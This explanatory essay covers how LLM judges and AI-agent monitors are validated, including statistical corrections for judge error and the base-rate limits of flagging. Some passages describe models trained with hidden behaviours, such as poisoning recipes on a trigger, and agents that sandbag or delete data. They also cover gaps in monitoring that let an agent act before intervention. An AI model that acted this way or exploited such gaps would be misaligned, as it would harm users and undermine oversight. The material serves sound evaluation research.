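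This time an oversized mark could explain the disagreement. If the ball landed a few millimetres out and disturbed the clay around it, the mark could have reached the line even though the ball didn't. The same may have happened in the 2024 final, when a line judge called Carlos Alcaraz's second serve out in the fifth set against Zverev. The umpire overruled the call, and Hawk-Eye's television graphic showed the ball out, but by less than the system's margin of error of about 3 mm. Two disputed balls are not enough to show that umpires who read marks call too many balls in, but tournament organisers could check for this bias by comparing every inspected mark with the television system's reading.

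The day after Ruud's match, the tournament director, Amélie Mauresmo, said that "the machine is not 100% reliable, so we keep the confidence to the human". Tennis Majors' *The machine is not 100% reliable* (2026) reports that when she was then asked whether the machine was less reliable than the human eye, she said she did not have an answer. Her argument needs that comparison, because umpires aren't 100% reliable either and a tournament has to choose between them and the machine.

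A better argument for her position is that players on clay can see the evidence behind an umpire's decision. Ruud could look at the same mark as Engzell, and Mauresmo pointed out that he had not seemed shocked by the ruling. Rybakina could only look at a graphic that did not match what she saw on the ground. People may reasonably prefer a judge whose mistakes they can see, even one who makes more of them, but then the tournament should give that as its reason instead of claiming greater accuracy.

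According to Tennis Majors, players would like the same system at every tournament, with the umpire able to overrule the machine when the mark plainly contradicts it. Under that rule, an umpire in Madrid could have inspected Zverev's mark and called the ball out if the gap was 4 or 5 cm. In Ruud's match, the machine's "out" call in his favour would have stood unless Engzell decided that a mark with no visible gap was enough to overturn it.

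## Language models as judges, 2023 to 2026: why agreement with people is not enough

Even when players and machines disagree about where a ball landed on clay, there is a fact about where it landed. There may be no such fact when a language model grades another model's answer as "helpful" or "toxic". Developers usually validate an LLM judge by comparing its verdicts with people's, which is a bit like testing Hawk-Eye by how often it agreed with the line judges.

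### What goes into a judge

To build an LLM judge, a developer writes a rubric, which is a set of instructions on what to look for and which verdicts the model may give. A program puts the rubric, the question and the answer into a template, sends the text to the model, and extracts the verdict from the reply. Some judges grade one answer at a time, while others compare two and choose the better one or declare a tie. Companies use the verdicts to rank models, moderate content and search for harmful outputs.

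Usami, Hara and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Judges Have Dark Current*, count all of these parts as the judge, along with the settings for generating text and the software that runs the model, so changing any of them creates a different judge. In one of their tests, the model Qwen2.5-32B chose the answer labelled as better in 82% of 102 pairs with neutral instructions, but in only 59% with stricter instructions. It never preferred one of two identical answers under either set of instructions, so passing that check was little evidence that it could find the better answer.

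Combining results from different kinds of test can also mislead. A smaller model, Llama-3.1-8B, declared a tie on all 40 pairs of identical ordinary answers but chose a winner in all 80 trials with two blank answers. The overall figure, a false preference in 67% of trials, doesn't show that every false preference came from the blank answers.

### The argument from human votes

MT-Bench, a set of questions for testing chat assistants, helped make LLM judges popular in 2023. Its developers collected people's votes on which of two answers was better, and argued that a strong model could stand in for the voters because its choices agreed with theirs. This argument was sensible for predicting people's preferences, which are slow and expensive to collect. The developers also reported that the way answers were presented could sway the LLM judges.

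Haldar and Hockenmaier later found, in *Rating Roulette*, that judges gave the same text different scores on different runs, and that the scores were "almost arbitrary in the worst case". Usami and colleagues took 60 pairs of answers that met the same requirements and showed each pair to Llama-3.1-8B in both orders. For 58 pairs, it chose the answer in the same position both times, so swapping the answers reversed its preference.

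Developers can detect these faults by repeating a question or swapping the answers, without knowing which answer is better. But a judge that passes these tests may still be consistently wrong, and a high rate of agreement with people can hide this too.

### 95% agreement and almost no skill

Suppose that a person and an LLM judge each check 1,000 answers for harmful content, and that nearly all the answers are acceptable.

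| | Person: harmful | Person: acceptable | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge: harmful | 1 | 25 | 26 |
| Judge: acceptable | 25 | 949 | 974 |
| Total | 26 | 974 | 1,000 |

The judge and the person agree on 950 of 1,000 answers, or 95%, but the judge identifies only one of the 26 answers that the person considers harmful. A judge that called every answer acceptable would agree with the person on 97.4%.

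Cohen's kappa is a statistic that corrects for the agreement we would expect by chance. If *p* is the observed agreement and *e* is the expected agreement, then

κ = (*p* − *e*) / (1 − *e*).

To find *e*, we suppose that the person and the judge keep their overall rates but choose independently. Both would then say "harmful" on 0.026 × 0.026 = 0.07% of answers and "acceptable" on 0.974 × 0.974 = 94.87%, so *e* is 94.94%. Kappa is therefore (0.95 − 0.9494) / (1 − 0.9494), or about 0.01. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than expected by chance.

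Kappa also has a weakness, because it depends on the base rate. The invented line judge in the first section had a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 95%. If 10% of balls are out, its kappa against the truth is 0.74. If only 1% are out, kappa falls to 0.25, even though the judge's sensitivity and specificity are unchanged.

A low kappa can therefore reflect lopsided cases instead of poor judgement. In *A Judge Should Know What Changed* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026), three annotators agreed on 97.6% of one group of sentence pairs, but a version of kappa for several raters was only 0.324 because almost every label was "same". The researchers had set their minimum standard in terms of raw agreement for this reason. Researchers who publish the four counts in the table don't have to choose between the two statistics, because readers can calculate either one, along with the judge's sensitivity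 and specificity.

### Does the verdict change when the answer does?

Chen's team wanted to know whether LLM judges detect scientific claims that go beyond their evidence. They made small edits to carefully worded sentences. For example, a sentence might say that a method may improve performance in this basin. Changing "this basin" to "all basins" widens the claim, and deleting "may" strengthens it. A valid judge should respond to both edits, but not to edits that only make the sentence more formal, reorder its clauses or change its formatting.

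These are planted cases, so the result depends on whether each edit does what the tester intended. One language model wrote the edits, and a second from a different family checked them. Three annotators then decided whether one sentence in each pair claimed more than the evidence supported, without knowing which sentence had been edited. Pairs of annotators agreed on about 85% of the 478 items. The models tested as judges came from different families than the models that wrote and checked the edits.

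The human check led the researchers to drop two kinds of edit, both meant to make a sentence longer without changing its claim. The model had padded these edits with phrases such as "as is well known", which assert something the evidence does not. A filter removed most of these phrases, but the annotators still couldn't agree well enough about the two kinds of edit. The researchers kept 246 edits that changed the claim and 96 that did not.

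They then measured two things:

- Invariance is the share of harmless edits after which the judge keeps its verdict.
- Responsiveness is the share of claim-changing edits after which the judge changes its verdict. (The paper calls this "construct sensitivity".)

Neither invariance nor responsiveness is enough alone. A judge that gives every sentence the same verdict has perfect invariance but no responsiveness, while one that reverses its verdict after every edit has perfect responsiveness but no invariance.

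Seven models graded the sentences. For each model, the researchers chose a cutoff for turning grades into verdicts that kept invariance at 0.90 or above. Average invariance was 0.945, meaning that verdicts usually stayed the same when nothing important had changed. Average responsiveness was 0.319, so the judges missed about two-thirds of the changes that mattered. Claude Haiku 4.5 had the highest responsiveness, at 0.561, and Llama 4 Scout had the lowest, at 0.093.

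The judges were better at noticing a wider claim than a stronger one. Their average responsiveness was 0.383 for edits that widened a claim and 0.262 for edits that strengthened it. The gap was in the same direction for all seven models, though for one it was only 0.003. Deleting a hedge such as "may" was the hardest change to catch, at 0.210. This is worrying because a model trained with such a judge could learn to drop its hedges without losing marks.

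The judges detected some of the changes, since they reversed their verdicts almost six times as often after an edit that changed the claim as after a harmless one. A different cutoff would have caught more changes, but the judges would also have reacted to more harmless edits. Most of the seven judges are small or inexpensive models, and they judged only whether claims in English went beyond their evidence. Stronger models might do better, and the figures may not apply to judging computer code or misbehaviour.

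The paper also claims more than the researchers tested. The abstract says that prompting a model for accuracy has opposite effects on the width and the strength of the model's claims, but the body lists that experiment as not yet run. The conclusion suggests that the researchers tested whether combining several judges improves responsiveness, but they did not.

### Labels that a program can guess from the surface

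Chen and colleagues also asked what public collections of labelled answers can reveal about a judge. They trained simple programs to predict which of two answers a collection labelled as better. One program used only length, one used features such as punctuation and the number of digits, and one used short sequences of characters. None was built to understand the answers. Across four collections, the best program for each matched between 55% and 67% of the labels, compared with 50% for guessing.

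RewardBench, one of the collections, restricted the length of the better answer in each pair to avoid favouring long answers. This made the shorter answer the right choice in 59.7% of pairs, so a program that always chose the shorter answer would beat chance without reading either.

The simple program's highest agreement was 67.4%, with the human votes from MT-Bench. A judge would have to agree with more of those votes than that to show more skill than the program, and even at 85%, some of its success might still come from the clues the program used.

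This doesn't show that LLM judges rely on those clues, or that the labels are wrong. People may prefer longer answers because they explain more, and sequences of characters carry some information about content. The programs also did much worse when the researchers trained them on one collection and tested them on another, in the two cases where they could do this.

The problem is more serious when labels come from how an answer was produced and nobody has read it. In a collection that some of the same researchers had built earlier, the labels were based on each answer's role in the pair, and the simple programs matched 99.6% of them. Even very high agreement with those labels would be almost worthless as evidence that a judge understood the answers. Chen's team recommends publishing the best simple program's score next to the judge's, which takes little effort and would quickly expose a collection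 like this one.

### When two verdicts are defensible

So far we have assumed that each case has one right label. A comment may be toxic if its writer meant it and harmless if it was a joke, and the text may not show which. Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues (2025), in *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy*, study cases in which a single careful rater could accept more than one answer. This differs from ordinary disagreement, in which each rater accepts only one answer but different raters choose different ones.

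Most studies make raters choose one answer anyway, which loses information. Suppose 55 of 100 raters label a comment toxic. Perhaps 55 are sure that it is toxic and 45 are sure that it isn't. But the votes would be the same if 40 were sure that it is, 30 were sure that it isn't, and the other 30 accepted either answer and split evenly. The paper proves that, under its model of how raters choose, researchers can't tell from the votes which answers raters found acceptable unless the options cover every possibility. For a yes-or-no question, that could mean adding "maybe" and telling raters to use it when both answers are reasonable.

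Forcing raters to choose one label can also favour the worse judge. Suppose that out of 100 comments, 60 are clearly harmless, 20 are clearly toxic and 20 could reasonably be called either. When they have to choose, the human raters call all 20 doubtful comments harmless. Judge A does the same but misses five of the clearly toxic comments, so it agrees with the raters on 95%. Judge B gets every clear case right but calls the doubtful ones toxic, so it agrees on only 80%. Judge A scores higher even though it is the only one that got clear cases wrong.

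Guerdan and colleagues looked for this effect in 11 rating tasks, including toxicity, factuality and relevance, using nine commercial models as judges. They compared the judge that scored best against forced choices with the one that scored best when raters could select every reasonable answer. The judge selected by forced choices performed up to 31% worse. In an earlier version of the study, with eight models, Mistral Small came first on toxicity when raters could select several answers but seventh when they had to choose one. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which came first under forced choice, was 30% less consistent with the human decisions than Mistral Small.

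The worst case doesn't tell us how large the effect usually is. Letting raters select several answers could also hide carelessness, since a rater can tick every box instead of choosing. Somebody still has to decide what to do with the doubtful comments, just as football's rule-makers had to decide where an arm begins. A moderator on a children's website might remove them all, while a newspaper might leave them up. Recording the raters' doubt lets each of them apply their own rule instead of relying on the answers raters gave when forced to choose.

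### When agreement is good evidence

Agreement with people is still useful if those people can find the right answer. Chen's test depends on this, because people decided which edits should change the verdict. The responsiveness score therefore measures agreement with people, on cases chosen because most of the annotators gave the same answer. The annotators also had to quote the words that went beyond the evidence, so others could check their reasons.

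A judge's rate of agreement with experts is easier to interpret if we know how often the experts agree with one another. Suppose two experts each answer 92% of yes-or-no questions correctly, and their mistakes are independent. They will agree with each other on about 85% of the questions. A flawless judge will agree with either of them on 92%, so it would fail a test that required 95% agreement. A judge that agrees with the experts more often than they agree with each other has therefore done well.

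Like any expert panel's judgements, blind labels from several experts, with reasons, are unreliable if the experts all overlook the same thing or can't answer the question. But experts can answer many practical questions, such as whether a summary contradicts its source. For these, such labels are probably the best reference standard available at a reasonable price.

### Checking the labels behind a claim

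Kutsyk and Zieliński (2026), in *Revealing Hidden Model Behaviors with Task-Specific Self-Reports*, used people to check an LLM judge whose verdicts supported their main results. They studied models that had learned a hidden behaviour through extra training. For example, one gave safe recipes unless the user asked about fish, in which case it might add a poisonous ingredient. They trained a small add-on that made such a model describe its own behaviour, and compared the add-on with an earlier method across seven hidden behaviours and a control.

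Each method produced 500 answers per behaviour. One LLM judge classified each answer by whether it described the hidden behaviour. If an answer didn't, a second judge sorted it into categories such as an invented behaviour or an ordinary remark about being a chatbot. A third judge classified correct descriptions by whether they were broad, such as "I give false information", or repeated examples from the training data.

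The researchers checked the final labels from which they had calculated their results, rather than each step of this process separately, because errors can accumulate across steps. If a label depends on three steps that are each right 95% of the time, and the errors are independent, all three will be right only 86% of the time.

The six raters were the first author, three volunteers and two LLMs (Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol). The method that produced each answer and the judge's verdict on it were hidden from all six. They rated samples of 173, 97 and 69 answers, one sample for each judge, with rare verdicts deliberately over-represented. The researchers then used the ratings to correct their totals, using methods described in the next section.

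| Result | LLM judge's labels | After correction |
|---|---|---|
| Invented behaviours, new method against earlier method | 29% against 59% | 35% against 59% |
| Broad descriptions of a habit of lying, out of 500 | 420 against 0 | about 110–150, with the earlier method still near 0 |
| Broad descriptions of a bias towards German nationalism, out of 500 | 13 against 37 | about 11 against 4 |

After correction, the new method still invented fewer behaviours, but by less than the judge's labels suggested. The reduction was between about a fifth and two-fifths, depending on which raters supplied the correction. The paper still says the method "roughly halves" invented behaviours, which somewhat overstates the result. The correction changed which method described the hidden behaviour more often for only one of the seven behaviours, German nationalism, where it put the new method ahead. However,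 each of these corrected rates rests on about seven answers per verdict, so one unusual answer could change it a lot.

The judge's kappa on whether an answer described the hidden behaviour was 0.61 with the first author and 0.31 with the majority of the volunteers. The author knows the behaviours best but also helped to define them, so the higher figure may partly reflect the author's own interpretation, conveyed through the judge's instructions. The author and the two LLM raters agreed with one another more closely than any of them agreed with the judge, which suggests that the judge made systematic errors. It was too generous overall, as most of the human raters rejected 36% of the answers it had accepted. For a model that phrased everything as a request for cooperation, the six raters cast 29 votes on answers the judge had accepted, and only three of those votes agreed with it.

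Kutsyk and Zieliński did not apply the correction to their headline figure. They asked each model 100 questions five times and counted a question as a success if at least one of the five answers described the hidden behaviour. By this measure, the new method averaged 66% and the earlier one 39%. The measure magnifies the judge's false positives. If the judge accepted a random 5% of wrong answers, about 23% of questions with five wrong answers would still count as successes. To check the headline figure directly, raters would have to label all five answers to a sample of the questions.

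## Correcting an automated judge's totals from a few checked cases

Kutsyk and Zieliński corrected their judge's totals without checking most of its verdicts. A tester can estimate how many answers are bad without knowing which ones. The tester needs a calibration set, a small sample of cases with trusted labels, to estimate how often the judge passes bad answers and how often it rejects good ones. The correction applies to the total for the whole batch, but each verdict remains as doubtful as before.

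### Working back from the flags

A judge's flags are a mixture of correct flags and false alarms. Let *t* be the true share of positive cases, *Se* the judge's sensitivity and *Sp* its specificity. The judge flags a share *Se* of the positive cases and a share 1 − *Sp* of the negative ones, so the total share it flags is

*p* = *t* × *Se* + (1 − *t*) × (1 − *Sp*).

We can observe *p*, and the calibration set provides estimates of *Se* and *Sp*. Only *t* is unknown, and rearranging gives

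*t* = (*p* + *Sp* − 1) / (*Se* + *Sp* − 1).

We subtract the flags that false alarms alone would produce, then divide by the difference between the judge's flag rates for positive and negative cases. Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published this formula in 1978 for estimating how common a disease is from screening test results.

Kim, Yoon and colleagues (2026) applied this correction to an LLM judge in *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers*. They had collected criticisms that human and AI reviewers made of 82 papers from *Nature* and its sister journals, and wanted to know how often two reviewers made the same criticism of the same thing. That meant comparing 65,704 pairs of criticisms, so they used GPT-5.4 as the judge. On a calibration set of 164 pairs, it correctly identified 61 of the 70 similar pairs (a sensitivity of 87.1%) and 91 of the 94 dissimilar pairs (a specificity of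 96.8%).

If this judge labels 10% of the pairs in a batch similar, the formula gives (0.10 − 0.032) / 0.84, or about 8.1%. In 1,000 pairs, the judge would correctly flag 71 of the 81 similar pairs and wrongly flag 29 of the 919 dissimilar ones.

If the judge calls only 2% of pairs similar, the formula gives an impossible −1.4%, because with these error rates the judge should call about 3.2% similar even if none of them are. The formula can also give more than 100%, if the share of pairs the judge calls similar exceeds its sensitivity.

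An impossible value may be due to chance, or the judge's error rates on the new cases may differ from those in the calibration set. Kim and colleagues set negative values to zero. That is sensible for a final estimate, but publishing the original value too would alert readers to a possible difference in error rates.

Here are their results for pairs of criticisms by different reviewers of the same paper:

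| Reviewers | Judge's figure | Corrected figure | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two people | 6.0% | 3.4% | 0–7.7% |
| A person and an AI model | 7.5% | 5.1% | 0.3–9.0% |
| Two different AI models | 20.7% | 20.9% | 16.2–25.4% |

The correction nearly halves the first figure and hardly changes the last. When about 20% of pairs are truly similar, this judge's misses and false alarms cancel out. When the share is lower, false alarms outnumber misses and the raw figure is too high. As a result, AI models appear to overlap about 3.5 times as much as people do in the raw figures, and about six times as much in the corrected ones.

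### How uncertain is the corrected total?

The calibration set has only three false alarms, and one more or one fewer would change the correction noticeably. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, first released in November 2025, brought the Rogan-Gladen formula to LLM judges together with a confidence interval that allows for this. They start from the variance of the corrected share, which is approximately

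[*p*(1 − *p*)/*n* + (1 − *t*)² × *Sp*(1 − *Sp*)/*m*₀ + *t*² × *Se*(1 − *Se*)/*m*₁] / (*Se* + *Sp* − 1)².

Here *n* is the number of cases the judge assesses, and *m*₀ and *m*₁ are the numbers of truly negative and truly positive cases in the calibration set. The first term shrinks as the judge assesses more cases, which takes little effort, but the other two shrink only as people label more cases. A weak judge has a smaller denominator, which increases the variance. If sensitivity and specificity are both 60%, the denominator is 0.04, so the variance is 25 times the sum in the brackets.

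With a small-sample adjustment, their method gives a 95% interval of roughly 2% to 11% for the batch in which GPT-5.4 called 10% of pairs similar. This interval is calculated for an unlimited number of judged pairs, so judging more pairs with GPT-5.4 cannot narrow it.

Lee and colleagues tested the intervals in simulations of a judge with 90% sensitivity and 70% specificity. The judge assessed 1,000 cases, and 200 others had trusted labels. About 95% of the corrected intervals contained the true share, as they should. Intervals around the raw share almost never did, except when the true share was near the value at which false positives and false negatives cancel out.

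They also worked out how to divide the labels between positive and negative cases. If the judge flags few cases, most of the uncertainty comes from the false-alarm rate, so most of the calibration set should be negative cases. For the batch with 10% flagged, the best split of 164 pairs would be about 134 dissimilar and 30 similar, instead of 94 and 70, which would narrow the interval by about an eighth.

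Correcting the total is much harder when the event is rare. Suppose only one pair in 1,000 is similar. GPT-5.4 would call about 3.28% of the pairs similar, compared with 3.19% if none were. To estimate the true rate with a standard error of 0.05 percentage points, a tester would need about 175,000 labelled negative pairs just to measure the false-alarm rate precisely enough. The tester could get the same precision by ignoring the judge and labelling 4,000 random pairs by hand. Even a judge with 99.9% specificity would need more than 5,000 labelled negatives.

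It is usually better for people to check the flags themselves, along with a random sample of the unflagged cases to avoid verification bias.

Using the judge can also give worse estimates than human labels alone when events are common. Lee and colleagues compared two uses of the same number of human labels: calibrating a judge that then assesses unlimited cases, or labelling a random sample of the cases and counting the events. If the judge's sensitivity and specificity are equal, both must exceed about 85% for calibration ever to do better. At 90%, calibration does better only when the event's true share of cases is between 17% and 83%.

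None of the seven judges tested on votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where people choose the better of two answers, was good enough, though Claude Opus 4.6 was among the closest. The smaller GPT-4.1-mini was good enough on AlpacaEval, an easier benchmark.

### Correcting the average instead

Prediction-powered inference, which Anastasios Angelopoulos and colleagues introduced in 2023, estimates how far off the judge's average is without calculating error rates. People check a random sample of the cases, and the tester compares their average with the judge's average on that sample.

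Suppose a judge flags 10% of 9,500 answers as bad. People check another 500 answers drawn at random from the same batch, and the judge assesses those 500 too.

| | People: bad | People: acceptable | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge: flagged | 35 | 20 | 55 |
| Judge: not flagged | 5 | 440 | 445 |
| Total | 40 | 460 | 500 |

The judge flagged 11% of the sample, but people found only 8% bad. It flagged three percentage points too many, so we subtract three points from 10% and get 7%.

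We could also start from the 8% that people found in the sample. The sample has slightly more flagged answers than the rest of the batch, 11% against 10%, so it probably has slightly more bad answers too. Subtracting that one-point difference from 8% gives 7% again.

But a one-point correction is too large, because the flags are only partly reliable. About 64% of the flagged answers in the sample are bad, compared with 1% of the others, so each extra flagged answer means only about 0.6 extra bad ones. An improved version called PPI++ therefore lowers the 8% by 0.6 points, to 7.4%. If the flags contained no information, PPI++ would make no adjustment and the estimate would be the people's count.

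All four methods give similar estimates here, but some are more precise:

| Method | Estimate | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| People's labels only | 8.0% | 1.2 points |
| Rogan-Gladen | 6.8% | 1.2 points |
| Prediction-powered inference | 7.0% | 1.0 points |
| PPI++ | 7.4% | 0.9 points |

To match PPI++, the tester would need about 1,000 checked answers instead of 500 with either of the first two methods.

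Chen, Lu and colleagues proved that this ordering holds generally in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (January 2026). When the checked cases are a random sample, even basic prediction-powered inference has lower variance in large samples than Rogan-Gladen, unless the judge is perfect. For yes-or-no verdicts, PPI++ makes the best possible use of the data.

They also compared the methods on human votes between Claude Opus 4 and three other models, with GPT-4o-mini and GPT-5.2 as judges. Each comparison had 414 to 494 votes. They used a random 10% of the votes for calibration, hid the rest, and repeated this 1,000 times. The average 90% interval for Claude's win rate was 27 to 30 percentage points wide with PPI++ and 76 to 96 points wide with Rogan-Gladen, out of a possible 100. The uncorrected intervals were narrow, but for some combinations of judge and opponent they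 never contained the true win rate.

However, the judges were too weak to help much. The calibration sets held only about 41 to 49 votes, and by the usual formula, those votes alone give an interval 24 to 26 points wide. When GPT-5.2 compared Claude with Qwen3-235B, it had a sensitivity of 64% and a specificity of 50%, which is not far from guessing. PPI++ couldn't make the weak judges informative, though it did prevent them from doing much damage.

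### When a calibration set can be reused

The Rogan-Gladen formula has the advantage that the calibration set doesn't need the same base rate as the new cases. Suppose the share of bad answers in the example rises to 20% the following month, while the judge's sensitivity and specificity stay the same. The judge will flag about 21% of answers. With the old 500 labels, Rogan-Gladen correctly gives 20%, but prediction-powered inference gives 18% and PPI++ only 14%. The last two methods assume that the labelled sample comes from the batch they are correcting, so they need new labels each month.

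In *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, Fiedler (May 2026) tested whether a judge can be calibrated once and the result used for every model it assesses. The questions came from MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice exam for language models, so the correct answers were known. The judges saw a model's reasoning without its final choice and had to say whether the reasoning led to the right answer. Fiedler compared two small models, Gemma 3 and Qwen 2.5.

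In biology, Gemma 3 was truly more accurate by 4.8 percentage points. This table gives the estimates with Mistral Large as the judge.

| Method | Gemma 3's estimated lead | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| No correction | −12.7 points | −17.3 to −7.9 |
| Rogan-Gladen, Qwen's labels used for both models | −33.0 points | −49.3 to −19.4 |
| Rogan-Gladen, each model's own labels | −0.2 points | −63.5 to +52.8 |
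| PPI++, each model's own labels | +14.9 points | +5.9 to +23.7 |

Using Qwen's labels to correct Gemma's score made a wrong estimate much worse. The judge had accepted 98.8% of Qwen's correct answers but only 74.6% of Gemma's, so the correction treated Gemma's lower score as a sign of more wrong answers. Dividing by *Se* + *Sp* − 1, which was only 0.38 for Qwen, magnified the error. With the same total number of labels as the shared calibration, PPI++ got the sign of the lead right, but its interval did not contain the true value.

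Fiedler suggests calculating *Se* + *Sp* − 1, known as Youden's *J*, separately for each model, and distrusting a shared calibration if the values differ clearly. This check would have given a warning in biology but not in mathematics, where the two models were almost equally accurate and the difference in *J* could have been due to chance. Yet the shared calibration still put Gemma 3 behind by 8.9 points in mathematics, with an interval that excluded zero.

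The check also requires some labels from the new model, which reduces the saving. It still seems worth doing, because without it the tester can't tell a real difference between models from a difference in how accurately the judge scores them.

Replacing the judge is easier, because the tester can run the new judge on the answers already labelled, without any new labelling. As Usami and colleagues argued, changing the prompt or a setting also makes a new judge, so the tester should do the same rerun after those changes.

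A judge's error rates can also change when the mix of cases does. Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Accuracy Profiles*, planted four kinds of flaw in answers and asked seven judges to pick the better answer from each pair. On 245 pairs that at least one judge had got wrong, Claude Sonnet 4.5 was right 89.7% of the time overall, but only 59.2% when the flaw was a missing qualification. The judge would probably do better on ordinary pairs, since these were unusually difficult. But if a new model leaves out more qualifications than the model used for calibration, the judge will miss more of the new model's flaws than the calibration predicts.

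Li and colleagues note that testers can correct the results for each kind of flaw separately. That would help, but each kind would then need enough labels of its own.

The same problem may affect the sixfold difference that Kim's team found. Their calibration set had no pairs in which both criticisms came from people, and they acknowledge that they did not test whether the judge's error rates carry over to such pairs. The set also had a high proportion of difficult negatives. Of its 94 dissimilar pairs, 27 (29%) contained two different criticisms of the same part of a paper, compared with about 9% of the pairs that the judge called dissimilar in the full comparison of human reviewers.

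If all three false alarms came from those 27 pairs, the false-alarm rate for human reviewers would be about 1% instead of 3.2%, and their corrected overlap would be 5.8% instead of 3.4%. The corrected overlap for AI models would barely change, so they would overlap less than four times as much as people do. Labelling 100 or 200 pairs of human criticisms would show whether this matters.

### When nobody has trusted labels

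Latent class analysis estimates judges' error rates from how often they agree with each other, so it needs no calibration set. Its two best-known versions assume that the judges make their mistakes independently.

Dawid and Skene (1979) developed a method for combining the judgements of several raters who assess the same cases. It first estimates the right answers, for instance by majority vote, and uses them to estimate each rater's error rates. It then re-estimates the answers, giving more weight to the raters who seem more accurate, and repeats both steps until the estimates barely change.

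Hui and Walter (1980) showed that two tests can be enough if people use both on two groups with different base rates. Each group produces four combinations of results, three of them independent, so the two groups give six equations for six unknowns: a sensitivity and a specificity for each test, and a base rate for each group. This works only if each test has the same error rates in both groups. Fiedler's judges would have violated that assumption if the two groups had been Gemma's and Qwen's biology answers.

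Independence is the harder assumption to defend. Suppose that two equally accurate judges answer yes-or-no questions, half of which have the answer "yes", and agree on 82% of them. If their errors are independent and equally common for both answers, each is right 90% of the time, since they are both right on 0.9 × 0.9 = 81% and both wrong on 0.1 × 0.1 = 1%. But other combinations also produce 82% agreement:

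| Both wrong | Both right | Only one right | Accuracy of each judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 81% | 18% | 90% |
| 6% | 76% | 18% | 85% |
| 11% | 71% | 18% | 80% |
| 21% | 61% | 18% | 70% |

We can't work out which row is true from the agreement rate alone, because a question that both judges get wrong looks the same as one that both get right.

A third judge doesn't necessarily help. Suppose two judges are near-copies that always agree and are right 80% of the time, while a third is right 90% of the time and makes its mistakes independently. The third judge agrees with the copies on 74% of the questions. A method that assumes all three judges make mistakes independently can fit these results perfectly with the copies always right and the third judge right 74% of the time. It would then rank the best judge last, and no one could detect the mistake from the verdicts alone.

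### Do language models make the same mistakes?

Language models learn from much of the same text, and developers often train one model on another's output, so shared mistakes are plausible. The study by Kim and colleagues found a 21% overlap among AI reviewers' criticisms, compared with about 3% among people's. This suggests shared mistakes but isn't direct evidence of them. The scientists rated more than 80% of the AI reviewers' criticisms as correct, so two models may raise the same point because both have noticed a real flaw.

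The scientists' comments are more worrying, because they revealed 16 recurring weaknesses that human reviewers did not share, including ignorance of what is normal in a field. GPT-5.2 criticised a particle physics paper for not publishing details that researchers at CERN, the European physics laboratory, normally keep internal. Claude Opus 4.5 criticised an ecology paper because its statistical models explained only 5% to 36% of the variation. The expert, who found 36% impressive, wrote, "I think the AI does not understand how hard ecology is!" Models from different companies made the same kind of mistake, although on different papers.

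In Fiedler's biology results, the judges Mistral Large and Gemma 4 each rejected 25.4% of Gemma 3's correct answers but at most 2.5% of Qwen's. In an equal mixture of correct answers from both models, independent judges with the same average error rates would both reject about 1.9% of the answers. Because Mistral Large and Gemma 4 both erred mostly on Gemma 3's answers, they would both reject at least 3.2%, unless they tended to reject different answers from the same model.

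Some of those rejections may not have been mistakes. The instructions asked whether the reasoning was accurate and sufficient, but the reference labels recorded whether the final choice was correct. If Gemma 3 picked the right option for a bad reason, both judges could properly reject its reasoning and still be counted as wrong. When both judges disagree with the labels, the labels may be measuring something different from what the judges were asked to assess. Agreement between the judges cannot show whether this is the case either.

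Similar accuracy is weak evidence that judges make the same mistakes. On the 164 labelled pairs of criticisms, four models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic each got 12 wrong (92.7% accuracy). They could have missed the same 12 or almost entirely different ones.

Anyone with a calibration set can check whether two judges' errors are independent by counting the cases both get wrong. If each judge is wrong on 30 of 300 yes-or-no cases, with the same error rate whether the right answer is yes or no, independent errors would overlap on about three cases, and about 1.2% of the verdicts the judges agree on would be wrong. If both are wrong on 15 cases, that share rises to about 5.6%.

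## Monitors of AI agents, 2024 to 2026: planted cases, rare events and subjects that adapt

Trusted labels are especially scarce when the judge is a monitor of AI agents. An agent is a language model with tools that let it act on its own, for instance by running commands, editing files or browsing the web. Testers need examples of misbehaviour to measure how much a monitor misses, but serious ones are rare, so they make most of their examples themselves. An agent may notice that such an example is a test.

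### What a monitor reads and what follows a flag

An agent's transcript records the user's instructions, the commands the agent ran, what came back and what the agent told the user. Many models also write out their reasoning before they act, in what researchers call a chain of thought. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), which accompanied the release of the company's flagship model in September 2026, compares three kinds of monitor:

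- A reasoning-only monitor sees the instructions and the chain of thought.
- An action-only monitor sees the instructions, the commands, their results and the agent's answers.
- A full-context monitor sees all of these.

The choice matters because different kinds of misbehaviour leave different traces. If an agent deletes a customer's data, the command is visible among its actions. If it deliberately does badly on a test of its abilities, which researchers call sandbagging, its actions may look just like those of a less capable agent, and only its reasoning might show the difference.

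A monitor usually returns a score or a category. OpenAI's monitor sorts suspected misbehaviour into 11 categories and gives it a severity from 0 to 4. Level 3 means a reasonable user would probably not expect the action and would strongly object to it. Level 4 means the action seems to be part of a wider plan. Every level 4 flag so far has been a false alarm, apart from those raised in tests with made-up cases.

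Inside the company, the system pages the security team about the most urgent flags. For customers, it can automatically pause or end a conversation, and in some products the user can read an explanation and decide whether to continue. The monitor runs alongside the agent instead of approving each step, so the agent can do harm before the monitor intervenes. Some requests from customers' own software arrive with nothing linking them, and the system can't join these into one transcript or stop the agent.

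### One bad transcript in 10,000

Somebody has to deal with the flags, and the share that are correct depends mostly on how rare the misbehaviour is. Suppose a monitor with 95% sensitivity and 99% specificity reads 1,000,000 transcripts, of which 100 contain serious misbehaviour.

| | Bad | Harmless | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 95 | 9,999 | 10,094 |
| Not flagged | 5 | 989,901 | 989,906 |
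| Total | 100 | 999,900 | 1,000,000 |

About one flag in 106 is correct. If a reviewer spends ten minutes on each flag, checking them all takes nearly 1,700 hours, or about 42 working weeks. That is still far less work than reading a million transcripts. But if the system paused the agent at every flag, it would interrupt about 10,000 harmless conversations to stop 95 bad ones.

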